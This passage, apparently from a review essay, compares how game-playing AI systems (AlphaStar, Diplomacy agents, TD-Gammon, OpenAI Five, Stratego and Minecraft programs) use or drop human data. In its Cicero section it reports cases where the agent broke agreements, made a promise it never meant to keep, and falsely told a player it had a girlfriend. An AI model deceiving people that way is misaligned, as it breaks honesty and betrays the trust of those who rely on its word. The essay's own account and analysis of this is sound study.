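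The KL penalty interrupts this process. If the imitator sometimes builds aircraft, the agent is penalized for abandoning them altogether, so it keeps practising with them. The penalty doesn't prevent new strategies. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional who advised the project, called the finished AlphaStar's play "unimaginably unusual".

Sampled build orders guide the agent's plan for a whole game rather than its single actions. From each human replay, Vinyals and colleagues extracted a summary, z, of the first 20 buildings and units the player made and of everything that appeared later. At the start of a training game, the agent may receive the z of a random replay and earn extra rewards for following it. The reward for the build order depends on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. If the human order was A, B,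 C, D and the agent built A, X, C, D, the distance is 1. Because z is an input to the network, a single policy can learn many plans without blending them into one. In ladder games, AlphaStar received no z and chose its own plan.

Build orders added 140 points to an agent that already had the KL penalty. Nobody tested them without the penalty, so their effects may partly overlap. The point differences are also hard to convert into win rates, because the paper gives an exponential formula and a normal approximation to it that disagree. A 400-point lead gives a 73% win rate under the first and 84% under the second, while the standard Elo formula would give 91%. The choice of formula doesn't change the order of the five versions.

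A more serious question is how far the result extends. The experiment used one map, only Protoss against Protoss, and no exploiters, and it stopped after 10 billion steps. At the full run's speed of 50,000 steps per second for each agent, that would take about 2.3 days, compared with 44 days for the full training. An agent that starts from scratch needs a long time to make its first useful discoveries, so a short experiment especially disadvantages it. Its rating of 149 doesn't show whether it had stopped improving or was just improving slowly.

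The choice of opponents may have widened the gaps, because they included 17 strategies trained from hand-picked human plans, such as an early rush or early flying units. An agent that has practised against human-like play should do well against these strategies. That might explain part of the KL penalty's 380 points, but it can't account for the weakness of the version without human data, which rated below a very weak bot.

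The ablation also removed human data without putting anything in its place. Developers could have tried rewards for intermediate goals, a simpler set of actions, or a sequence of practice tasks that led up to the full game. The evidence supports only the conclusion that this method, with this budget, needed human data. DeepMind went further in its October post, claiming that a system would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies without prior knowledge. DeepMind's early attempts at pure self-play in Go were unstable too, before AlphaGo Zero succeeded with a different method.

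### Reinforcement learning on fixed replays

AlphaStar's RL stage added both a new objective, winning, and a huge number of new games. Mathieu and colleagues separated the two by testing offline RL, which learns from rewards in a fixed set of recorded games. They used about 1.4 million human games with all three races on ten maps, and their programs played new games only to measure their strength.

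Their offline actor-critic method first trains an imitator μ and a network V that estimates how a game between people will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. It then changes a copy of the imitator, π, according to

$$\Delta\theta \propto \rho_t\,\big(r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \theta}$$

Here θ is the weights of π, and a_t is the action the human took in situation s_t. The reward r_t is zero until the game ends, and γ, just below 1, slightly discounts later results. The factor ρ_t corrects for the difference between π and the imitator. A human's action becomes more likely if V rises after it, for example from 0.10 to 0.16, and less likely if V falls. Ordinary imitation would copy the action in both cases.

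The table gives the main results. The first five programs play all three races, and the AlphaStar versions have a separate network for each.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 1,380 |
| Imitation, fine-tuned on wins by top players | 1,485 |
| Offline actor-critic | 1,548 |
| Offline actor-critic, with a correction for stability | 1,563 |
| Imitation with a value network and search during play | 1,578 |
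| AlphaStar's fine-tuned imitators | 1,545 |
| AlphaStar after league training | 2,968 |

Rewards clearly helped, as the three programs that used them for more than choosing replays were 168 to 198 points stronger than the plain imitator. But fine-tuning the imitator on top players' wins, a simpler method, added 105 points, which is most of that gain. The best program had an expected score of only 63% against this fine-tuned imitator. AlphaStar's old imitators, which specialised in one race each, were about as good as the offline RL programs.

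The league-trained AlphaStar rated 1,423 points above the AlphaStar trained only to imitate humans. Mathieu and colleagues caution that the AlphaStar versions aren't directly comparable with their own programs and that the league used several orders of magnitude more computation. Even so, the difference suggests that AlphaStar improved mostly by playing new games rather than by replacing the imitation objective with rewards.

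Attempts at a second round of improvement support the same conclusion. The method above uses V, the value of human play, to evaluate actions. That estimate is out of date once the policy changes, so ordinary RL would replace it with the value of the new policy. When Mathieu and colleagues did this, the program's win rate rose at first and then fell. Training a policy to imitate the results of search, the method used in AlphaGo Zero, also failed here, because the policy soon concentrated on a few actions with exaggerated values. In self-play, a program that overrates an action tries it, loses and corrects the mistake, but recorded games can't provide that correction for actions people never took.

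The result of a human game is also a poor guide to how well either side played. Matchmaking pairs players of similar strength, so a weak player wins about as often as a strong one, and the winner of a game between two weak players would lose to either player in a professional match. Mathieu and colleagues trained one imitator with the result of each game as an input, but setting that input to a win afterward did not change how it played.

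### Smaller leagues and other routes

SCC shows that league training can work with much less computation than AlphaStar used. Each of its agents experienced about 30 years of StarCraft, compared with 200 for AlphaStar. SCC's imitator beat the Elite bot in 97% of games after fine-tuning, and 58 days of league training added more than 1,500 Elo. In a live event in June 2020, SCC beat two professional champions, TIME and TooDming, 2–0 each. During training, it had also won five-game matches against four other players, but it beat the strongest, a Grandmaster with 5,500 MMR, only 3–2.

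Those matches were all Terran against Terran on one map, without AlphaStar's camera restriction, and only four games were against professionals. But SCC also did well in other settings. Wang and colleagues tested it against a bot that sees the whole map and gathers resources faster than the rules allow. The imitator won 8% to 38% of these games, depending on the map and the opponent's race. After RL, SCC won at least 96% in every combination, including maps and races it had not encountered during RL.

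SCC's training still used human data in several ways. The agents started from the imitator, and they received a KL penalty for diverging from it and rewards for following human build orders. Wang and colleagues found that exploiters had great difficulty discovering the reaper rush, a common early attack, from wins and losses alone. They therefore started a new exploiter from the current main agent, instead of the imitator, and rewarded it for following a particular human plan. The main agents then learned to defend against the rush. As with AlphaStar, starting from human play didn't confine SCC to familiar strategies. It won one game with massed Vikings, flying units that it landed to fight on the ground. People seldom play this way, but some later adopted it.

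A second attempt to reproduce AlphaStar with limited resources had more trouble. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes a Zerg program trained at the Chinese company Tencent. According to Wang and colleagues, the Tencent team struggled to reproduce AlphaStar's imitation stage and league, so they added hand-written rules to guide exploration and fine-tuned six imitators on selected sets of games. The program was about as good as two human players who didn't specialise in Zerg and were in the Master league, just below Grandmaster. ROA-Star (Huang and colleagues, 2023) changed the league by giving exploiters specific goals and training agents to infer what the opponent was doing.

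Human knowledge can also shape the set of actions a program chooses from. *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-Length Game of StarCraft II* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that chooses among common action sequences extracted from expert games, which cut the number of possible actions by about a factor of ten. With equal computing resources and training time, it was more effective than mini-AlphaStar, a reduced version of AlphaStar built by the same researchers. Such a program still depends on recordings of human games, even if it has no imitation stage.

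Later work has not repeated the human-data ablation with a longer run. *Compiled Agency* (2026) instead uses coding agents (language models that write and test software) to develop players for games including StarCraft II and Civilization. Language models' training data usually includes a lot of human writing about such games, so even a strong player made this way wouldn't show that human knowledge is unnecessary.

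*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a simpler strategy game than StarCraft II. Its developers used human games to check their simulator. They replayed 10,000 ranked games, and the board matched the real game's exactly after every turn in all of them. Those games averaged about 630 recorded moves, while StarCraft II games are much longer and have far more possible actions at each step. Success with self-play in Generals.io is therefore weak evidence of how long AlphaStar would need to learn without replays.

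## Population tests and human tournaments in Diplomacy

In Go or StarCraft II, a program faces one opponent at a time, so a rating summarises its strength fairly well. In Diplomacy, the six other players determine which alliances are possible, and the same program can look excellent or hopeless depending on who they are. SearchBot, which adds a one-turn search to an imitation policy, has had these average scores:

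| The six other players | SearchBot's average score |
|---|---|
| Copies of its own imitation policy | 52.7% |
| Copies of DipNet, an earlier imitator | 51.1% |
| People on the website webDiplomacy | 26.6% |
| A random mix of agents from 2020 to 2022 | 7% |
| Copies of DORA, trained by self-play without human games | 1.1% |

The first three results come from Gray and colleagues, the fourth from Bakhtin and colleagues and the last from *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. A player as strong as its opponents would average 14.3%. SearchBot's score falls from 53% to 1% partly because its opponents get stronger, but it also plays less like the agents further down the table.

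### One against six

Most studies seat one copy of agent A with six copies of agent B, then do the reverse. Anthony and colleagues use this design because it resembles the way people play, where each person wants to do well among others who think differently. They also use it to test whether a newcomer could invade a population, an idea they take from evolutionary game theory.

The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so if A averages 20% among six copies of B, each B averages 13.3%. The reverse test matters because A may have learned to exploit one of B's habits without being better in general. If A scores above 14.3% among six Bs and B scores below it among six As, A is probably the stronger player. If each scores below 14.3% among six of the other, strength alone can't explain the results, and the two agents probably coordinate in incompatible ways.

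Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. Gray and colleagues mostly use the sum-of-squares system, while Anthony and colleagues give one point to the winner, or split it equally among the survivors if the game lasts about 80 game-years.

### Self-play from a human starting point

*No Press Diplomacy* introduced DipNet, a network trained to imitate players in more than 150,000 human games. It predicted 61.3% of orders for single units when given the player's earlier orders for that turn, but only 23.5% of complete sets of orders. DipNet still beat Albert, the best hand-written program of the time. One DipNet among six Alberts won 28.9% of its games outright, while one Albert among six DipNets won 5.8%.

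The same team then trained DipNet further by self-play, rewarding it for gaining supply centres and for the final result. One RL agent among six imitators won 14.0% of games, whereas one imitator among six RL agents won 6.2%. In games with a mixture of agents, the two types had similar ratings.

Bakhtin and colleagues later described this RL agent as stronger among self-play agents but weaker among imitators. The data fit the first claim, but the second is doubtful. Seven equal players could win at most 14.3% of games each, so the agent's 14.0% among imitators doesn't indicate weakness. Retests also showed no clear weakness. Among six DipNets, the RL agent scored 15.1% in a study by Anthony and colleagues and 18.9% in one by Gray and colleagues. Among six copies of a better imitator, it scored 10.5% and the original DipNet scored 11.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

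RL changed how the agent cooperated. *No Press Diplomacy* measures what share of support orders go to another player's unit, and how often that support makes the difference between success and failure. The product of the two rates is the share of all support orders that decisively helped another player. It was about 1.1% in no-press games between people, 0.75% in games between imitators and 0.48% in games between RL agents. The RL agents supported other players' units more often than the imitators did, but their support was less likely to affect the outcome.

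Anthony and colleagues had more success with a method that treats self-play as repeated imitation of improved moves, much as AlphaGo Zero does. Their strongest version, FPPI-2, also starts from a human imitator. It repeats the following steps:

1. On each turn, sample some candidate moves, half from the original human imitator and half from the latest policy.
2. Sample moves for the other six players from an earlier version of the agent, picked at random.
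3. Use the value network to estimate the result of each candidate against those moves, and play the candidate with the best average.
4. Train the next policy to imitate the moves selected in this way, and the next value network to predict the results of the games.

One FPPI-2 agent scored 19.4% among six DipNets, and one DipNet scored 0.8% among six FPPI-2 agents. The gain from self-play was therefore much larger against self-play agents than against imitators. In the training curves, the agents soon stopped improving against DipNet but kept improving throughout training against a mixture of other RL agents.

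Even the ranking of the RL methods depended on their opponents. FPPI-2 easily beat FPPI-1, both as one player against six and as six against one, yet FPPI-1 scored 26.4% against six DipNets, seven percentage points more than FPPI-2. (Anthony and colleagues write that FPPI-2 did best against every algorithm, but their own table shows FPPI-1 doing better against DipNet.) A match between the two would therefore have been little help in choosing an agent to play with people.

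### Imitation with one turn of search

Gray and colleagues improved on DipNet without RL. They trained a new imitator on 46,148 games, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings, and added a search of the current turn. For each power, the search takes the moves to which the imitator assigns the highest probability, about five for each unit the power controls. It then computes an approximate equilibrium among those moves. To evaluate a combination of moves, it simulates two or three more turns with the imitator playing all seven powers, then estimates the final scores with a value network.

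This search relies on human data both to suggest moves and to predict what follows. Its predictions are good when the other players behave like the imitator. Accordingly, SearchBot had its best result, 52.7%, against six copies of its own imitator, while one imitator against six SearchBots scored 0.9%. Most of the benefit came from very little search, since considering only two moves per player already made the agent far stronger.

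Another agent in the study, BRBot, assumes that the other players are pure imitators and plays whatever scores highest against them. It scored 69.3% among six imitators, compared with SearchBot's 52.7%. But BRBot scored only 11.1% among six SearchBots, while SearchBot scored 17.2% among six BRBots. A best response can fail when its model of the other players is wrong, as BRBot's was against SearchBot. SearchBot scores lower against imitators because it allows for opponents who also look for good moves.

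SearchBot then played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, with an average score of 26.6% and a standard error of 3.2 points. It ranked 17th of the site's 901 no-press players. To find out whether people could learn to beat it, Gray and colleagues also invited the top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to play alone against six copies of each bot. In 35 games against each bot, the experts averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the new imitator and 5.7% against SearchBot. They played SearchBot last, after practising against the other two, so the order of the games doesn't explain their poor results. However, six identical bots interpret one another's moves perfectly, while a lone human has to work out how to cooperate with them.

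### DORA without human games

AlphaStar's ablation left open whether an enormous number of possible moves alone makes human data necessary. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* tested this in the two-player variant, France against Austria, with an agent called DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration).

DORA learns by self-play from random weights. On each turn, it computes an approximate equilibrium over about 50 candidate moves per player, then trains a policy network to propose the equilibrium moves and a value network to predict their results. But a move the policy network never proposes can't enter the equilibrium. In one position, Austria had more than four million valid combinations of orders, and only two would dislodge a dangerous French army, so random sampling would almost never find either one.

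DORA instead takes a good candidate move and changes the orders of a few neighbouring units. It generates about 1,000 such variations during training and adds one to the candidates if it would beat the current equilibrium. In a comparison of training methods, this "double oracle" step raised the agent's rating by 96 Elo points, while adding random moves raised it by 29.

Five leading players of the variant, including the one ranked first, played 26 games against DORA after practising as much as they wanted. DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own randomised choices. It won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. So a program can master the map, the rules and the huge number of possible moves without human examples.

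The seven-player results were very different. The table also includes a second DORA agent trained with another random seed and an agent whose training started from human play.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | Second DORA | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
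| SearchBot | Human-start agent | 0.5% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

DORA scored below average when it played against six SearchBots, but it was not simply a weak player, because SearchBot did not do well against six DORAs either.

### Conventions as the explanation

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* attributes these results to the game having many equilibria. Suppose England and France both have a unit next to Belgium and want to capture it from Germany. England could move in with French support, or France could move in with English support. Either plan works if both players expect it, but if both move, they block each other, and if both offer support, neither moves. If people let England move 90% of the time, a French newcomer who always supports England succeeds 90% of the time, and one who always tries to move succeeds 10% of the time. In a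 population with the opposite convention, these success rates would be reversed. An agent can't learn from self-play alone which convention people use.

The two DORA runs are good evidence for this explanation. They used the same algorithm and differed only in their random seed, yet each scored far below 14.3% among six copies of the other. If one run had just been better trained, it should have scored well against copies of the other. This is only one pair of runs, but Anthony and colleagues got a different result with FPPI-2, whose runs all started from human imitation. An agent from one run averaged 12.7% among six from another, so the agents remained nearly compatible even after self-play.

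The human-start agent allows a more direct test. It used DORA's method of learning values from an equilibrium on each turn, but started with policy and value networks trained on human games. During self-play, its candidate moves always came from the original human policy. If DORA does poorly among human-like players because it hasn't learned human conventions, this agent should do much better among them but have no special advantage among DORAs. As expected, it scored 36.3% among six SearchBots and 3.2% among six DORAs. The network design can't explain the first result, because SearchBot retrained with the same design scored only 13.9% among the original SearchBots.

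Starting from human play was not enough to preserve the benefit. When self-play could change the source of candidate moves, the agent scored 20.5% among SearchBots after 100,000 training updates, compared with 34.3% when the source was fixed. The fixed version also declined with more training, from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000. Bakhtin and colleagues later confirmed that unregularised agents drifted away from human play, becoming worse at predicting human moves as training went on.

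However, conventions probably don't fully explain DORA's score of 11.0%. An agent trained from scratch without the double oracle step scored 3.5% among six SearchBots, and a short period of training with that step raised the score to 8.0%. Better exploration therefore more than doubled the score without any human data. DORA might have gained more from further training or a larger network, but the incompatibility between its two runs suggests that it would still have lacked human conventions.

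### How piKL weighs reward against human play

A KL penalty can keep an agent from drifting away from human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* introduced piKL, a search method that applies this penalty relative to a fixed human imitation policy τ, with λ setting its strength. The version for Diplomacy works over many rounds. In each round, every player samples a move, and the search updates Q(a), the average reward that move a would have earned against the others' moves so far. A player's next policy is

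$$\pi(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)}{\kappa + \lambda}\right)$$

The number κ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. In that limit, the formula becomes

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

This is also the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty when the values Q are fixed. It multiplies each move's human probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the move's value, then normalises the results. The policy stays close to human play when λ is large and depends mostly on reward when λ is small.

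Suppose move A has an expected score of 0.5 and move B has 0.4, but people choose A 10% of the time and B 90%. At λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.1 × e⁵ ≈ 14.8 for A and 0.9 × e⁴ ≈ 49.1 for B, so the agent plays A 23% of the time. At λ = 0.02, it plays A 94% of the time. The two moves are equally likely when λ = 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046.

A move with a human probability of exactly zero stays at zero, however good it is. A rare move can still become likely if it is good enough. A move that people choose once in a million times needs an advantage of λ log 1,000,000, or 13.8λ, to become as likely as a move they almost always choose. That advantage is 14 percentage points of expected score at λ = 0.01, but only 0.14 points at λ = 0.0001.

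A pure imitator predicts some blunders that a real player would notice and avoid. piKL shifts probability away from moves with poor values, so it can predict human moves at least as well as the imitator while playing much more strongly.

### Diplodocus among 62 people

No single λ describes every player, since some choose habitual moves and others calculate carefully. Bakhtin and colleagues' agent, Diplodocus, therefore draws λ at random from several values when its search models the players. During games, these values are 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. In the example with moves A and B, a player modelled this way would choose the better move about 81% of the time, compared with 10% for a pure imitator.

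Diplodocus itself plays with λ = 0.01 on the first turn, to make its openings more varied and more human-like, and with λ = 0.0001 after that. At the lower setting, the penalty hardly restricts its choice of moves, as the calculation for rare moves shows. The human policy then affects its play mainly through its predictions of other players' moves and the values it learned in training.

Training follows DORA's procedure, except that the regularised search replaces the ordinary equilibrium calculation and the human policy τ never changes. Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions. Diplodocus-Low modelled players with λ of 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 or 0.1.

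They first tested these agents in games where the other players came at random from a population of earlier agents. Seven of the agents used the same network design:

| Agent | Use of human games | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | KL penalty, smaller λ | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty, larger λ | 28% |
| DNVI-NPU | Human start, candidate moves from the human policy | 20% |
| BRBot | Best response to pure imitators | 18% |
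| DNVI | Human start only | 15% |
| HedgeBot | Imitation and search, without RL | 14% |
| DORA | None | 13% |

Each score has a standard error of one point. Starting self-play from human play gained about 2 points over DORA, and a lasting KL penalty gained another 13 or 14. In AlphaStar's ablation, the penalty also added much more than RL from the human starting point did. The agents here also differed in how they searched during games, but Bakhtin and colleagues found a similar advantage for the regularised agent when all agents used the same search. The version they tested, Diplodocus-High, improved its score while still predicting human moves well.

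The decisive test was a tournament with people. It had 200 games and 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that a bot was present but not which player it was. Turns lasted five minutes, and the game could end at random from 1909 onwards, so that sessions took only a few hours. Four agents played 50 games each:

| Agent | Elo rank | Elo | Average score |
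|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% |

The rankings cover the 43 participants, including agents, who played at least five games. The Elo calculation adjusts for the strength of the opponents and for which country a player received, since some countries have better starting positions. A human with 13 games ranked second, with a rating of 162.

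The results show that Diplodocus plays at expert level among these players, but not that it is better than the best people. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't clearly separate it from BRBot either. The difference of 4 points between Diplodocus-High and BRBot has a standard error of almost 6. Diplodocus had a clearer advantage in the earlier population test. Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and all three picked a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

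The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is 14 points, nearly three times its standard error, so human data almost certainly helped. But DORA, which trained without human games, still scored 13% in this mixed field, close to the average of 14.3% though far below the best players. The contractor who ran the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, which makes small differences between agents even less certain.

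Conventions matter even more in Hanabi, a fully cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own, because a hint is useful only if the partner interprets it as intended. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses piKL with several values of λ to model people of different skill, then uses RL to train an agent to partner with them. It keeps the human policy fixed as the anchor, because an anchor that changed with the agent could also drift away from human conventions.

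### Cicero's moves and messages

The original game allows private messages, which makes cooperation much more effective. In the human games that *No Press Diplomacy* analysed, foreign support was decisive 23.6% of the time when players could message each other privately, compared with 7.7% in no-press games. Promises are not binding, so a player also has to judge whether a proposed alliance is sincere.

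Language is itself a convention, and as Bakhtin and colleagues point out, an agent that trained only with copies of itself would almost certainly not invent English. Cicero, Meta's agent for the full game, therefore learned to write from people. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, which combines a language model with a planner trained by RL.

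The dialogue model learned English and the customs of negotiation by imitating messages from human games. Its developers labelled those messages with the moves the writer and recipient seemed to be planning, so the model learned to produce messages that fit a given plan. During a game, the planner uses the board and the conversation to predict everyone's moves, chooses a plan for Cicero and passes it to the dialogue model. Filters then discard messages that make no sense or would harm Cicero's position. Cicero's choice of moves comes from search and RL, but the dialogue model was not rewarded for winning, so it did not learn from game results which messages persuade people.

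Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. These results are strong evidence that the whole system plays well, but not that its messages helped, since Diplodocus used a similar planner and could already beat most people without sending any.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) tried to separate Cicero's strategy from its communication in about two dozen games with people. It confirms that Cicero can win most games, but attributes this more to its strategy than to its communication. Imitation made Cicero's messages fluent, but according to the study, people remained better at persuasion and deception. The study also argues that to master the game, an agent would need to keep its words consistent with its actions.

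Cicero has also drawn criticism for dishonesty. Meta had tried to make it truthful, but *AI Deception* (2023) found cases in its game records where it broke agreements and one where it made a commitment it never intended to keep. As Austria, it attacked Russia after agreeing not to. It also misled a player into thinking it had a girlfriend. Imitation can easily explain the girlfriend claim, since people mention their private lives in messages and a model trained to predict those messages will do the same.

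The two criticisms can both be right, because an agent may deceive people without being good at profiting from it. The broken agreements are also ambiguous, because Cicero makes new plans as the game develops, and a promise that matches its plan when it writes the message may conflict with a later one. That doesn't explain the promise it never planned to keep, and it makes little difference to the ally it attacks. The selected examples in *AI Deception* show that the efforts to make Cicero honest did not fully succeed, but not how often they failed.

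### Language models as players

Later work starts from general language models, which have already learned English and a good deal about human games from their training text. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for the no-press game. The model reads a description of the board and gives one unit's order at a time, so it makes a series of small choices instead of one choice among an enormous number of combinations. DipNet worked through its units in a similar way, but each of DipLLM's training examples also includes an estimate of the next order's value. The model therefore learns how good an order is, not just whether someone played it.

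*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the game with messages. After each round of negotiation, the model summarises its agreements in a private diary, rates its relationship with every other power from "Enemy" to "Ally" and states which promises it intends to keep. It doesn't see the full conversation again when it writes its orders, so it depends on that summary. The diary gives researchers a statement of the model's intentions before each move, which they lacked for people and for Cicero, although the stated intentions may not match what determines the model's orders.

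*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how people and language models negotiate. It uses another language model to label the tactics in their messages, such as reassuring a player about their position, and examines which tactics correlate with success. These correlations may not be causal, because a player who is already winning may find it easier to reassure others.

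Results for language models also depend on who the other players are. A tournament in which language models fill all seven seats would show how well they play with one another, but DORA also did well in that kind of test. Only games with people can show whether a language model has learned the conventions that people use.

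## Comparison across games: where human data could be dropped

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but AlphaStar's short training run without them failed. DORA mastered Diplomacy's map without human games but did not learn the conventions of human players. Three games are too few to show why the results differ. Developers have built strong programs for several other games, some starting from human games and some without them.

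### Neurogammon and TD-Gammon

The oldest comparison comes from backgammon. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes two neural-network programs he wrote. Neurogammon learned experts' preferences from recorded games and won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad, playing at a strong intermediate level. TD-Gammon started from random weights and played against itself. Its network estimates the result of a position, and the program makes whichever legal move leads to the best estimate. After each move, training adjusts the weights w by

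$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Y_t is the estimate at move t, α sets the step size, and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. If the estimated chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, the network raises its estimate for the previous position and, more weakly, for earlier ones. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces Y_{t+1}.

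Neurogammon and TD-Gammon differed in their inputs as well as the source of their training signal. Neurogammon's network received the checker positions and hand-crafted features, such as the strength of a blockade. The first self-play networks received only the checker positions, yet the best of them, with 40 hidden units and 200,000 training games, played about as well as Neurogammon. When Tesauro gave the self-play networks Neurogammon's features too, they played far better than Neurogammon. The second comparison is fairer because the inputs match. It shows that TD-Gammon did not need expert moves, although it still benefited from expert knowledge in its features.

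Search doesn't explain the improvement, since Tesauro added a two-ply search (the program's move and the opponent's reply) only in version 2.0. Version 1.0 lost 13 points in 51 games against three leading players, or about a quarter of a point per game. Version 2.1, with search and more training, lost by one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Experts also changed their play after studying the program. For 30 years they had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a risky move called slotting, but it almost disappeared from tournaments once TD-Gammon rated an alternative higher.

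### Dota 2 with hand-written rewards

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions per hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned the game by self-play, playing 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, although people quit 3,140 of those games early.

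OpenAI Five used no human games, but its developers supplied a lot of human knowledge. They drew on their familiarity with Dota 2 to reward it for collecting resources and for other intermediate successes, and they report that these extra rewards were important for training. Hand-written scripts bought items and chose the order in which heroes gained abilities. AlphaStar made comparable decisions about what to build with the help of statistics from human replays, so the two programs differ partly in whether they used human rules or human examples. The matches also used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and left out a few items that let a player control several units.

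Training OpenAI Five took ten months and 770 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day). The developers changed the network or the game more than 20 times during training, and carried the old weights over each time. They then trained a new agent, Rerun, from random weights with the final setup. It used about a fifth of the computation and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. In this case a strong starting policy didn't lead to the strongest final one, although the old weights came from self-play rather than from people, and Rerun also had a cleaner training schedule.

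### Stratego, dou dizhu and Generals.io

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The more than 10^33 possible arrangements are too many for the search methods that succeeded in poker. DeepNash, the DeepMind program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), therefore learned both to arrange and to move its pieces through self-play, without search. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it ranked third among players on the Gravon website.

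Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) went further in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Their program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. He had three weeks to look for weaknesses in a program that could not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Its self-play training took a week on 16 H100 GPUs, and the whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train. Its computing cost was about a 500th of DeepNash's, and it used about a 30th as many self-play games.

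Part of the saving came from a simulator that runs on GPUs and was designed for about 10 million board updates per second, and part came from the learning method. In a game of hidden information, a player who always makes the same move reveals what its pieces are, so a policy that concentrates too quickly on a few moves becomes easy to exploit and stops learning. Ataraxos uses a KL penalty to counter this. The penalty pulls the policy towards random legal moves, rather than towards human moves as AlphaStar's does, and it weakens during training as the updates become smaller. In Stratego, a KL penalty could therefore keep play varied without a human reference policy. At test time, a separate network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces so that the program can search.

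Dou dizhu is a Chinese card game in which a landlord plays against two cooperating peasants. *DouZero* (2021) learned it by self-play. Sokota and colleagues later beat DouZero with a version of Ataraxos, which also learned from scratch.

The newest example is the agent in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Its reward depended only on whether it won or lost, and it trained for seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and ranked first in all ten weekly standings during its two months on the public ladder.

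### Suphx in mahjong

The networks of Suphx, a mahjong program from Microsoft Research Asia, first learned from human games on the Japanese website Tenhou and then continued learning through self-play (*AI in Human-computer Gaming*, 2021). Li, Koyamada and colleagues (2020) report in *Suphx* that the program ranked above 99.99% of Tenhou's officially ranked players.

Suphx's developers added three methods to deal with mahjong's long matches and hidden tiles. A match has several rounds, and a player who is ahead may deliberately lose one to protect the lead. To avoid penalizing such a loss during RL, another network predicts the final result after each round, and the prediction is used as a reward. To speed up learning, the developers began with an agent that could see every hidden tile. During a match, Suphx also simulates games at the start of a round to adapt its policy. Starting with human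 data worked well in combination with these methods, but the result doesn't show that mahjong requires it.

### Minecraft from online videos

Minecraft provides the clearest test of a human start outside the three main games. A player begins in a randomly generated world and gathers materials to make better and better tools. Plenty of people post videos of themselves playing, but a video doesn't record which keys they pressed. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, solved that problem in stages:

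1. Paid players recorded 1,962 hours of play along with their key presses and mouse movements. A network with about 0.5 billion weights learned to infer the action in each frame from the frames before and after it. It got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movements.
2. The researchers collected about 270,000 hours of online video, filtered it down to 70,000 hours of suitable play and used this network to label the actions.
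3. A second network of similar size learned to predict those actions from past frames only, which is ordinary imitation learning. Training took nine days on 720 V100 GPUs.
4. The researchers fine-tuned the imitator on narrower sets of games, then trained a smaller version, with 248 million parameters, by RL.

Labelling the actions in a finished video is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. If the inventory appears in the next frame, the player almost certainly pressed the inventory key, but the earlier frames may contain no sign that they were about to. Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 hours of recorded play, costing about $2,000, would have been enough for the first step.

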